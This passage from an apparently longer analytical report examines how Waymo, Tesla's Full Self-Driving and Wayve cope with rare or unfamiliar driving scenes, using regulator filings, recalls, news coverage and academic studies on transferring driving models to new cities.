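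Some cars also did not slow down once inside construction zones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a ride in San Francisco that May in which a Waymo car carrying a couple accelerated to dangerous speeds through a construction zone while police chased it.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones more reliably and rank them above other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, and improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in that situation. Separately, Waymo changed how it identified planned construction and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered a zone.

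Waymo's response was thorough on paper, as it addressed both of the company's explanations and added a fallback for when the driving system's confidence was low. All its driverless cars had the software by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report the return until 29 July, so the return was probably gradual.

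### Did the fix carry over to new closures?

Construction sites differ in which lanes are closed and how the cones, signs and vehicles are arranged. If the June software fix had given the cars a general ability to stay out of closed lanes, it should have worked at sites that Waymo's engineers had never seen, and the following months tested whether it did.

Eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins, who cites Waymo's next recall filing (26E086). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Rivers reports that three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones on 9 November.

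The June fix was clearly incomplete, but it is harder to judge whether it helped at all. Waymo reported 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly. If the fleet drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate may have fallen sharply.

The counts also don't show how many different scenes were involved. All 13 spring entries happened on three days. Waymo's report doesn't give exact locations, but several cars may have made the same mistake at the same closure, since they were running the same software. In that case, the software might have misread only three or four scenes. The eight autumn incidents were spread over up to 37 days, so they may have involved a wider variety of closures.

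The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations, so some of the autumn entries may have involved the newer system. Those entries would still be evidence against Waymo's ability to handle closed lanes, but weaker evidence about the June fix.

Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers both recognition and priority, as the description in the spring did. Waymo had tried to correct both in June, so either the corrections did not extend to all the new scenes or something else was going wrong.

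The wording of the 6 November update suggests that Waymo had changed its approach. Reducing a car's exposure to closed lanes means keeping it away from them, much as Waymo did with floods, rather than improving how it handles them. That works for closures Waymo knows about, but not for one that a crew has just set up or moved, and it did not prevent the entries on 9 November.

The record suggests that the June fix generalized only partly, if at all. Waymo's engineers had identified the problem and had data from at least 13 examples, as well as a strong incentive to fix it. Their cars still failed in a kind of scene that human drivers routinely encounter on US freeways.

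### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rivers reported that DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the reason was that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment present. Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

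The order applied only in California, but about a week later Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the US. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Recall 26E086 followed on 19 November. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, the cars were still off the freeways and Waymo was working on a remedy.

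The ban effectively protects freeway workers, who are vulnerable to cars at full speed, but it doesn't make the cars any better at interpreting closures. Crews also close lanes on city streets, where Waymo still operates. Misreading a closure is less dangerous there because the cars move more slowly and can stop more easily.

### The police traffic break

Rivers reports that the Waymo car that tried to pass a police traffic break briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked its way there too. Rivers places this a day after three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, which would make the date 10 November, not 6 November as Potter reported. Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. But a car that gets past the officers could endanger people who are clearing debris and believe no traffic is coming.

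Waymo's published remedies mostly do not cover this situation. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an open freeway with no cones, where that improvement would not apply. The recall over officers directing traffic by hand concerns intersections. The recall for closed lanes is the most relevant, since police had in effect closed every lane, but the three entries on 9 November involved lanes that crews had marked with cones.

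A human driver who understands that police can take control of a road will apply that knowledge in all these scenes, by waiting for an officer at an intersection, staying behind a weaving patrol car and slowing down for flashing lights at roadworks. Waymo's remedies treat these as separate problems. Its learned model may have some shared representation of police authority, but the traffic break is evidence that this representation was too weak or had too little influence on the planned path. Waymo has not said what caused the incident, so it is unclear whether the car failed to recognize the traffic break or recognized it and tried to pass anyway.

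Hogan expects the company to work through such scenes "recall by recall". This may work for common scenes such as construction zones, but it is less promising for rare ones, because the next scene may not resemble any that Waymo has fixed.

### Evidence in Waymo's favour

In a statement quoted by Wilkins, Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". In June it called freeway construction zones "an area of improvement", according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. These are the company's own descriptions, but the filings also contain evidence of a working safety process. Waymo found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, restricted operations on the day of the flood, and withdrew from freeways in states that had not ordered it to.

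Unlike human drivers, a driverless fleet can also be corrected all at once. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in 13 days and the construction-zone software in about the same time, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of people. But a fault can spread in the same way, as it did with the new prediction method in 2025. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars misread a line of cones, a mistake that one human driver might make but the next might well avoid.

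Most of the failures also ended without a crash. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the spring entries, and Rivers reports none from the autumn ones. This is consistent with Waymo's claim that its cars are good at detecting people and objects even when they misread the scene. In the school-bus filing, Waymo likewise said that the sensors for detecting vulnerable road users kept working while the cars passed buses.

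But 24 entries are too few to show that entering a construction zone is safe. Even if each entry had a 12 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no collisions in 24 entries. The true uncertainty is larger, because several entries may have been at the same site under similar conditions. A construction zone also contains hazards that a car cannot avoid just by detecting objects, such as a worker who steps into the lane because it is supposed to be closed.

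Waymo's cars partly succeeded in some of these cases. The car at the flood detected the water, the cars at the school buses initially stopped or slowed, and the car at the intersection followed the officer until its view was blocked. The cars presumably handle many other scenes correctly, but those successes don't lead to recalls and seldom make the news. Counting only failures therefore makes the cars look worse than they are. NHTSA has requested the number of school buses each car had met, which would correct this bias for school buses. For closed lanes, Waymo could publish how many its cars passed correctly in the months before and after the June update.

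## How does Tesla's Full Self-Driving behave in unusual scenes?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has crashed in sun glare, fog and dust without warning its driver in time, according to NHTSA. The agency is also investigating reports that FSD drove through red lights and into oncoming lanes. None of these scenes is rare, and there is little public evidence about stranger ones, such as a police traffic break, because drivers correct many of FSD's mistakes before they leave any evidence and Tesla keeps many details of its crashes confidential.

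The supervised product and Tesla's robotaxis need separate treatment. A crash in a supervised car usually takes two failures: the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver doesn't correct it. Roughly,

crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share the driver fails to correct

If the software made one such mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 99 out of 100, the car would crash once every million miles. Without a driver to correct the mistakes, it would crash a hundred times as often.

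### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA began investigating FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crash reports. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can end in a recall. The inquiry covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to analyse six more incidents.

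Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and, at the same time, added software to recognize when the cameras can't see well enough. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each additional crash NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

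The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. NHTSA's second summary, which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports Tesla's own assessment that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

Nine crashes is a small number for three million cars, but NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Tesla told the agency that these limitations had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged.

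### Recognizing a poor view

Training on foggy recordings helps only if the image still contains some trace of the car ahead. If the sun saturates part of a camera's sensor, or dust completely hides a stopped truck, training can't recover the missing information. The system has to detect that information is missing and respond to that.

This is a different task from driving. FSD's network outputs steering and acceleration whatever the cameras deliver. It may find no vehicle in a washed-out part of the image, just as it finds none on an empty road, although one scene calls for caution and the other doesn't. The system therefore also needs an estimate of how far away it could have detected a vehicle if one had been there. To be useful to the driver, a warning has to come while the car still has this much room:

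distance needed = v × (t_detect + t_alert + t_driver) + v² / 2a

Here v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration when braking. The three times are how long the software takes to recognize the problem, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long the driver takes to react. At 65 miles per hour, with a total delay of three seconds and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 147 metres to stop, including 87 metres before the brakes come on.

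In fog that limits the view to 100 metres, a driver who took two seconds to react could not stop in time, even if the alert came as soon as an obstacle was visible. The car would have to slow down before the obstacle appeared. An alert one second before impact leaves 29 metres, about half the distance needed just to brake.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, and how much time then passes before any alert and before FSD switches itself off. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognize. Tesla may find this last question hard to answer in full, since it may learn about some of these conditions only from crashes.

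Looking through the windscreen helps a driver, but it doesn't show how much the cameras can see. A driver may see well enough with a sun visor down and assume that the cameras can too. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

### The cost of false alarms

A more sensitive detector would warn earlier but also raise more false alarms. Suppose the view is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 10,000. A detector that caught 95 per cent of those minutes, and gave a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of the others, would still produce about ten false alarms for every correct alarm, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

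In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A silent yellow alert is easier to miss, though it makes false alarms less annoying. The agency also asked for the detector's counts of correct and false detections, and about any changes since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

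Tesla has also had trouble with the opposite error. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022 into Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly, and closed it the same day it sent the July letter. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency had found little demonstrated hazard.

One possible remedy is to improve the camera images. Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. The technique uses rawer sensor readings, which could plausibly preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses, but it can't reveal a truck behind a cloud of dust. More than a year after the call, NHTSA was still asking which cars and software versions had the technique.

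The agency also requested all materials related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. Radar works through fog and dust, so the title may suggest that Tesla saw a safety benefit in it, but it doesn't show that radar would have prevented these crashes. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026.

### Red lights, oncoming lanes and railway crossings

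NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation of traffic violations in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The incidents caused 23 reported injuries and no deaths.

| Alleged behaviour | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
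| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one of these.

Most of these situations are ordinary, so a shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain these mistakes. In at least some of the red-light incidents, FSD seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection. The software may have detected the red light and then responded to something else, such as a green light for another lane. Waymo's cars made a similar mistake when they stopped for school buses and then drove on too early.

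Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Something about its layout, signals or map data may have repeatedly caused the software to make errors, which would make it a novel situation for FSD even though people drive through it every day. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but that doesn't show that FSD has improved at other confusing intersections.

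The agency is particularly concerned about FSD surprising drivers. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and some lane changes into oncoming traffic left little time to intervene. A driver waiting at a red light has good reason to relax. If the car then accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it moves four metres in two seconds, which may be enough to put it in the path of cross traffic.

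By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) also lists violations at railway crossings as part of the alleged defect, whereas the opening document mentioned crossings only as another place where such behaviour might occur. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what FSD perceived, whether that conflicted with the map, and what FSD planned to do. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

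Tesla originally had to report by 19 January 2026. In March, Jain (2026) wrote in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* that NHTSA had granted five more weeks and that Tesla had over 8,000 potential violations to review.

### What drivers' reports leave out

Those 8,000 potential violations are about a hundred times the number of reports NHTSA had listed in December. Many may turn out to be legal manoeuvres, but the gap suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law, since drivers who brake in time have little reason to report it to a regulator.

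Some owners record how far they drive between interventions. This seems to measure mistakes that never lead to a crash, but the results depend heavily on who is driving. Enthusiasts who log their trips may know which junctions FSD handles badly and switch it off before they get there. Nervous drivers may take over when nothing is wrong. The software also changes every few months, so an average over a year mixes several versions.

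The logs are most biased in novel situations. A driver who saw a patrol car weaving across the freeway would probably take over at once, so the log would show an intervention but not whether FSD would have stayed behind the patrol car. Videos are biased differently, because people tend to post drives that went unusually well or badly.

An independent test with trained drivers on a fixed route avoids some of these problems, but it is unlikely to include rare scenes. If a scene occurs once in a million miles, the chance of encountering it during a 1,000-mile test is about 0.1 per cent. Testers would learn more by staging a traffic break or a hand-signalled intersection on a closed road and letting FSD continue until a collision was close.

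### Fatal crashes with the details removed

Companies must tell NHTSA about serious crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla reported 236 for July 2026, a record for one month, and four were fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described more of these crashes. These counts also include crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, and a growing fleet would produce more crashes even if the software stayed equally safe.

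Journalists have identified some of the crashes by matching local news to Tesla's filings. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash at a junction in New Jersey, and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash. The filings confirm that driver assistance was on, but they don't show what the software had detected or, in the stop-sign case, whether it was FSD or Autopilot.

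Important details are also missing from the public record of two other crashes. In October 2025, two 2020 Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes at night, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla confirmed in its filings that driver assistance was engaged with the cars at 0 mph. But Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and the field for the system's operating area as confidential business information.

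The software might have stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there, or for a reason that had nothing to do with the road. Each would need a different fix, but the public records don't show which one happened. The Dutch regulator approved FSD Supervised in April 2026, but its safety review isn't public either, because the regulator sealed it at Tesla's request.

"Engaged" also doesn't mean that the software caused the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. In the visibility inquiry, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so the count includes crashes in which the driver took control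 ten seconds before the crash.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has claimed FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a June letter to NHTSA and called the analysis behind such claims "weak and misleading".

FSD's record includes its driver's corrections. Comparing it with human driving can therefore show whether a person using FSD crashes less than a person without it, but not how well FSD drives on its own. The comparison can also make FSD look safer than it is if drivers switch it off in bad weather or at difficult junctions, because the hardest miles then count as human driving.

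*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, argues that the record is getting worse. Crashes with airbag deployment in Teslas using driver assistance rose 186 per cent off highways, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, and 160 per cent on highways, to 536. Motorhead reports that crashes grew faster than miles driven. Some of the worsening may come from more difficult roads rather than worse software, because city streets and other non-highway roads made up 42 per cent of FSD's miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. A rising crash rate alone does not support the title's claim that FSD and robotaxis have become less safe than humans.

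### Does a huge fleet cover the long tail?

In a post that NHTSA quotes in its July letter, Tesla said its global fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes. The company concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

The first part of this argument is strong. At that rate the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day and would meet a once-in-a-million-miles scene about 200 times daily, which no test programme could match.

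A scene that a car drives past improves the model only if Tesla notices that the recording is unusual, collects it, and trains on it with enough weight to change what the model does. Tesla has had trouble finding its own FSD crashes in a uniform way, which suggests that this isn't automatic, although it may use different tools to search for crashes and for training clips. Frequent exposure evidently hasn't been enough even for common scenes, since NHTSA is investigating FSD's behaviour in glare and at red lights, both of which the fleet must have met an enormous number of times.

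NHTSA asked Tesla whether the post is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. It asked the same about 14 other public claims, including a reply by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions". These claims could affect safety because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road.

Another quoted post presents a video of FSD driving around an emergency vehicle as evidence that it adapts to unexpected scenes. This may well have been good driving in that situation, but it would be a mistake in a traffic break, when drivers are supposed to stay behind the emergency vehicle.

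### Robotaxis in Austin and beyond

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic*, 2025). Tesla doesn't disclose how many cars it now operates, so outsiders can't tell how many run without Tesla staff aboard. Community trackers counted only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston in June 2026 (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

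In October NHTSA estimated the fleet at 1,000 cars, counting both Model Ys and the new Cybercabs. A month earlier, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) had given the same estimate for Cybercabs alone, when Tesla had put only a small number into service. The figure is probably a rough estimate. Lambert suspects it reflects cars Tesla has registered with Texas, not all of which are carrying passengers.

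Tesla reported in July that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Thirty people together drive about that far in a year, and the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had filed four more crash reports for its automated driving system, one of them classified as a remote-operator collision. If a remote operator was steering, Tesla could reasonably leave the crash out of the software's record. But the reason the operator took control would still matter, since the software may have been unable to continue.

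Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash data and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. A Level 4 car needs no human to keep it safe within its operational design domain. It can get remote help after stopping safely by itself, but it can't need a remote operator to prevent a crash, so the number of interventions alone doesn't settle whether Tesla's claim is true.

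The clearest allegation about the taxis' own driving concerns school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) responds to a petition supported by three videos. The agency lists four incidents and no crashes, and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. School-zone limits resemble the temporary rules that Waymo's cars have broken. The street looks much the same when the lower limit is in force, so the car must use a flashing light or a printed timetable to determine that it applies. The failure rate is unknown, as it is for Waymo's school-bus violations.

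NHTSA's visibility inquiry covers only the supervised versions of FSD, but the taxis also rely on cameras and now run the same software as customers' cars. A taxi with nobody at the wheel can't alert a driver to brake, so the car itself has to slow down, stop or request help early enough. A Cybercab passenger who saw a stopped truck through the dust could not brake for it, because the car has no pedals.

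## Can a model drive in a city it has never seen? The evidence from Wayve

In a February 2026 press release published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve reported that its software had driven in more than 500 cities that were new to it ("zero-shot") across Europe, North America and Japan within a year, using one model and no detailed maps. Wayve said no other company had driven zero-shot in that many cities in a year.

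There is reasonably good evidence that a single model can manage ordinary traffic in a new city with a human supervising. But Wayve's own figures suggest that its model drove far worse at first in a new country, and they provide very little information about rare events.

### What "zero-shot" means here

In machine learning, "zero-shot" usually means that a model has had no examples of a task before the test. Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* explains that Wayve uses the term more loosely, to mean that the model drove in a city without being fine-tuned for it. Recordings from that city could still be in the general training data, which spans more than 70 countries. Wayve had no local data at all for 219 of the cities, or a little over 40 per cent.

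Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the company's test cars had never driven in 62 per cent of the first 90 cities. Most of these were not completely new to the model, because Wayve had a small amount of data from carmakers and other partners for 47 per cent of the 90 cities. It had no data for 14 per cent, or about 13 cities.

A city without data may still be fairly familiar to the model. Slides by Fabris give Minato, Japan, as an example of such a city. This is presumably the ward in central Tokyo, since the tour also visited neighbouring Chiyoda. Wayve collects data in Tokyo with its own cars, so the model may have trained on very similar streets a few kilometres away. Varese in Italy, another example from the slides, looks like a stricter test, because Wayve's other data-collecting fleets are in London, the San Francisco Bay Area and Stuttgart.

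The test is harder without detailed maps because the model has no stored layout to use on a street it has never seen.

### Ten thousand supervised hours

Wayve covered the first 90 cities in 90 days, with more than 10,000 hours of driving, about half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve says the driving included stormy highways in Montana, hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and narrow backstreets in Yokohama. This is strong evidence that the software doesn't need engineers to prepare each place in advance.

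How well the model drove is much less clear. Wayve ran the test itself, a human supervised every hour, and the company's account doesn't define success or give the number of times the human took over. Wayve could have completed the 10,000-hour tour whether the human took over once an hour or once every thousand hours.

### Moving to the US, Germany and Japan

Wayve has published more about moving its model to a new country. According to Automotive World, the company began testing in the US in late October 2024 and released its results in March 2025, soon after opening a German test centre. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports the American and German figures, and UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) covers Japan.

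| Move | Before local training | After local training |
|---|---|---|
| UK to US | Worse than in the UK | 5 times better with 100 hours of US data; 40 times better with 500 hours, comparable to the UK |
| UK and US to Germany | 3 times better than the first US test | Not given |
| To Japan | Completed drives on the first day | Twice as good after a month |

All these results are Wayve's own. UKTN describes the measure used in Japan as the company's internal metric, and EV Magazine doesn't name the quantity that improved in the US. That quantity might be the distance between interventions, and a 40-fold gain could then mean going from 5 miles to 200 or from 500 miles to 20,000.

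A car can complete drives on its first day in a country and still perform far below its usual standard. If a 40-fold improvement brought Wayve's model up to its British level, it started in the US at about a fortieth of that level. The first German result was three times the first American one, so it would be less than a tenth of the British level, assuming Wayve measured all three in the same way.

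Wayve needed only 500 hours of local data, which it collected in eight weeks. The model learned from this data to handle four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short on-ramps. Changing the vehicle also hurts performance, because the cameras sit in different places and the car responds differently to the controls. Wayve reported an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of data from a new vehicle.

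Wayve attributes the better start in Germany to more diverse training data. Another explanation is that Germans and Americans both drive on the right. When Wayve first took the model to the US, it had trained only on British roads, where people drive on the left. It had already learned to drive on the right when Wayve took it to Germany. To separate the two explanations, Wayve could train one model on British data alone and another on the same amount of data from several countries where people drive on the left, then test both in Germany.

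### What researchers find when models change cities

Academic studies often use Boston and Singapore, which differ in road layout and in the side people drive on. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained an end-to-end model called SparseDrive only on Boston recordings, then tested it in three districts of Singapore:

| Test area | Average path error | Collision rate |
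|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

This is an open-loop test, so the collisions are planned paths that would have hit something in the recording. The Boston rate is too close to zero for the ratios to mean much, but both measures got worse in all three districts. The results also varied widely within Singapore, so a single score for "a new city" can hide large differences between districts.

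The researchers then let the model adjust itself during the test, without any human driving to copy. The collision rate fell from 0.45 to 0.25 per cent in One-North, but only from 0.51 to 0.47 per cent in Holland Village.

The training method matters as well as the data. *RoCA* (2025) added a module to an existing planner and trained both in Boston. In Singapore, with no adaptation, the combined system's collision rate was less than half that of the original planner.

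In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop test of a model that received the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles rather than camera images. The model succeeded if it reached its goal within a nine-second scenario. A model trained by imitation in Boston succeeded in 42 per cent of Singapore scenarios.

They then built a simulator from a map of Singapore, its speed limits and its typical traffic density, and filled it with copies of the model that practised driving among one another. Each copy gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training maximized, roughly,

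reward − λ × D

where D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the behaviour learned in Boston, and λ sets how much that counts. The second term keeps the driving humanlike, because the reward alone would allow any odd manoeuvre that reached the goal. Success rose to over 90 per cent without a single recording of a Singaporean driver.

A change of driving side doesn't always cause trouble. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a model entirely by this kind of practice, without imitating human driving. A version trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to follow the local lanes rather than to keep right.

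A likely reason for the difference is how the models were trained. A model that imitates Boston drivers learns from recordings in which everyone keeps right, and those recordings don't show whether this is a universal rule or a local custom. If a model is instead rewarded for making progress along whatever road it is on, the reward doesn't favor either side. But the two studies differ in other ways too, and neither model had to find the lanes in a camera image, as Wayve's does.

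Wayve's training data includes driving on both the left and the right, which should help its model infer from the scene which side to use. Wang and colleagues interpret Wayve's work as evidence that large models can transfer to cities similar enough to their training data, but still need local recordings for cities with distinctly different traffic. Wayve's experience in the US fits this interpretation.

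### A new city is not a rare event

A new city mostly changes things that a car encounters all the time, such as lane widths, signs and how people give way. Mistakes therefore show up within minutes, and a few hundred hours of local driving contain many examples of the right behaviour. The Boston model could learn most of what it needed from a map because much of the difference between cities is in the roads themselves. But a map doesn't show temporary situations, such as a flagger directing traffic at a junction.

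Local recordings also contain few rare events. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Wayve's 500 hours of American driving would cover 10,000 miles, which gives about a 1 per cent chance of encountering a particular scene that occurs once in a million miles. The tour's 10,000 hours would give only about an 18 per cent chance. The tour must have included some odd scenes, but Wayve hasn't published a list of them with the outcomes.

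In Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025), Wayve's marketing director, Rudi Rankin, explained how the model handles situations where it is unclear whether to stop or go: "We solve that through millions and millions of examples of pedestrians." That approach works for pedestrians at crossings, who are common in every city, but it isn't possible for a scene that has only a handful of examples anywhere.

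Success in unseen cities is some evidence that a model can handle novel situations, because a model that had only memorized its training streets would fail there. But a model that drives well in a new city may still handle other novel situations badly. In the Fail2Drive simulator tests, models coped fairly well when a familiar hazard looked different and badly when a scene required a new kind of behaviour. Most differences between cities are closer to a change in how familiar things look.

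### Test rides in odd scenes

Tech Brew took a 20-minute ride in Detroit, on a route Wayve had planned in advance. The car waited for a cyclist to cross before it turned right. Later it stopped at an intersection near some roadworks, where a construction worker was gesturing at it. The safety operator gestured back, took over and drove on, so we don't know whether the car would have understood the gesture, stayed put or moved at the wrong moment.

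Auto Trader's *A ride in a self-driving car* describes a journalist's undated ride in London. The car easily handled complicated roadworks that had not been there the day before, and it read signs giving the hours of a bus lane. But it also started to overtake a bus that was waiting in a queue, and the driver had to brake and reverse. At a crossing, the car and a woman in a wheelchair both hesitated, then the car accelerated just as she began to cross. Wayve has tested in London since 2018, so unfamiliarity with the city probably doesn't explain either mistake.

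Juergen Dickmann, an independent engineer with two decades of experience in automated driving, rode in a Wayve car through Leonberg, near Stuttgart, in December 2025. The most difficult moment in his account, *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025), was a 90-degree left turn in an old-town street that parked cars had narrowed to little more than one lane. A delivery van was coming the other way. The Wayve car slowed early, kept right and got through without forcing the van to brake hard.

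The driving was skilful, but Wayve has a data-collecting fleet in Stuttgart, so the drive did not test the model in an unseen place. There was also no heavy rain, snow or low sun that morning. Dickmann was cautiously optimistic afterwards, but still had questions about how to make a safety case for an opaque model and how far simulation can cover rare events.

London cab driver Phil Farrelly said that two autonomous cars came face to face on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge and caused a traffic jam until their safety drivers took over, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). The cars may not have been Wayve's, because Farrelly didn't say whose they were and Waymo and Baidu also test in London. If the account is accurate, the cars faced a situation that recordings of human drivers can't contain, a meeting between two automated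 cars. People settle such meetings with small gestures, and a car that has learned to respond to human drivers may get no useful cue from another automated car.

### Wayve's taxis and carmaker deals

Wayve's first public service began in London on 3 September 2026. According to Wayve (2026), Uber customers can ride in one of its Ford Mustang Mach-Es anywhere in the city except the airports. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for one year, each with a licensed driver who watches the road and can take control.

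The companies would need a separate permit and Transport for London's consent to remove that driver. The government plans to bring its wider law on automated vehicles into force in the second half of 2027. In a June survey of 1,053 London adults, 42 per cent opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 per cent supported them. Respondents' most common worry was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations or emergencies.

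Most of Wayve's planned products also keep a human responsible. Nissan intends to launch a driver-assistance system with Wayve's software in Japan in fiscal 2027, and Dickmann reports that a wider rollout, including North America, should follow. Mercedes-Benz has signed a production deal to put the software in cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). For these products, software that drives well in many countries is commercially valuable even if the driver has to handle rare scenes.

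### The missing intervention rates

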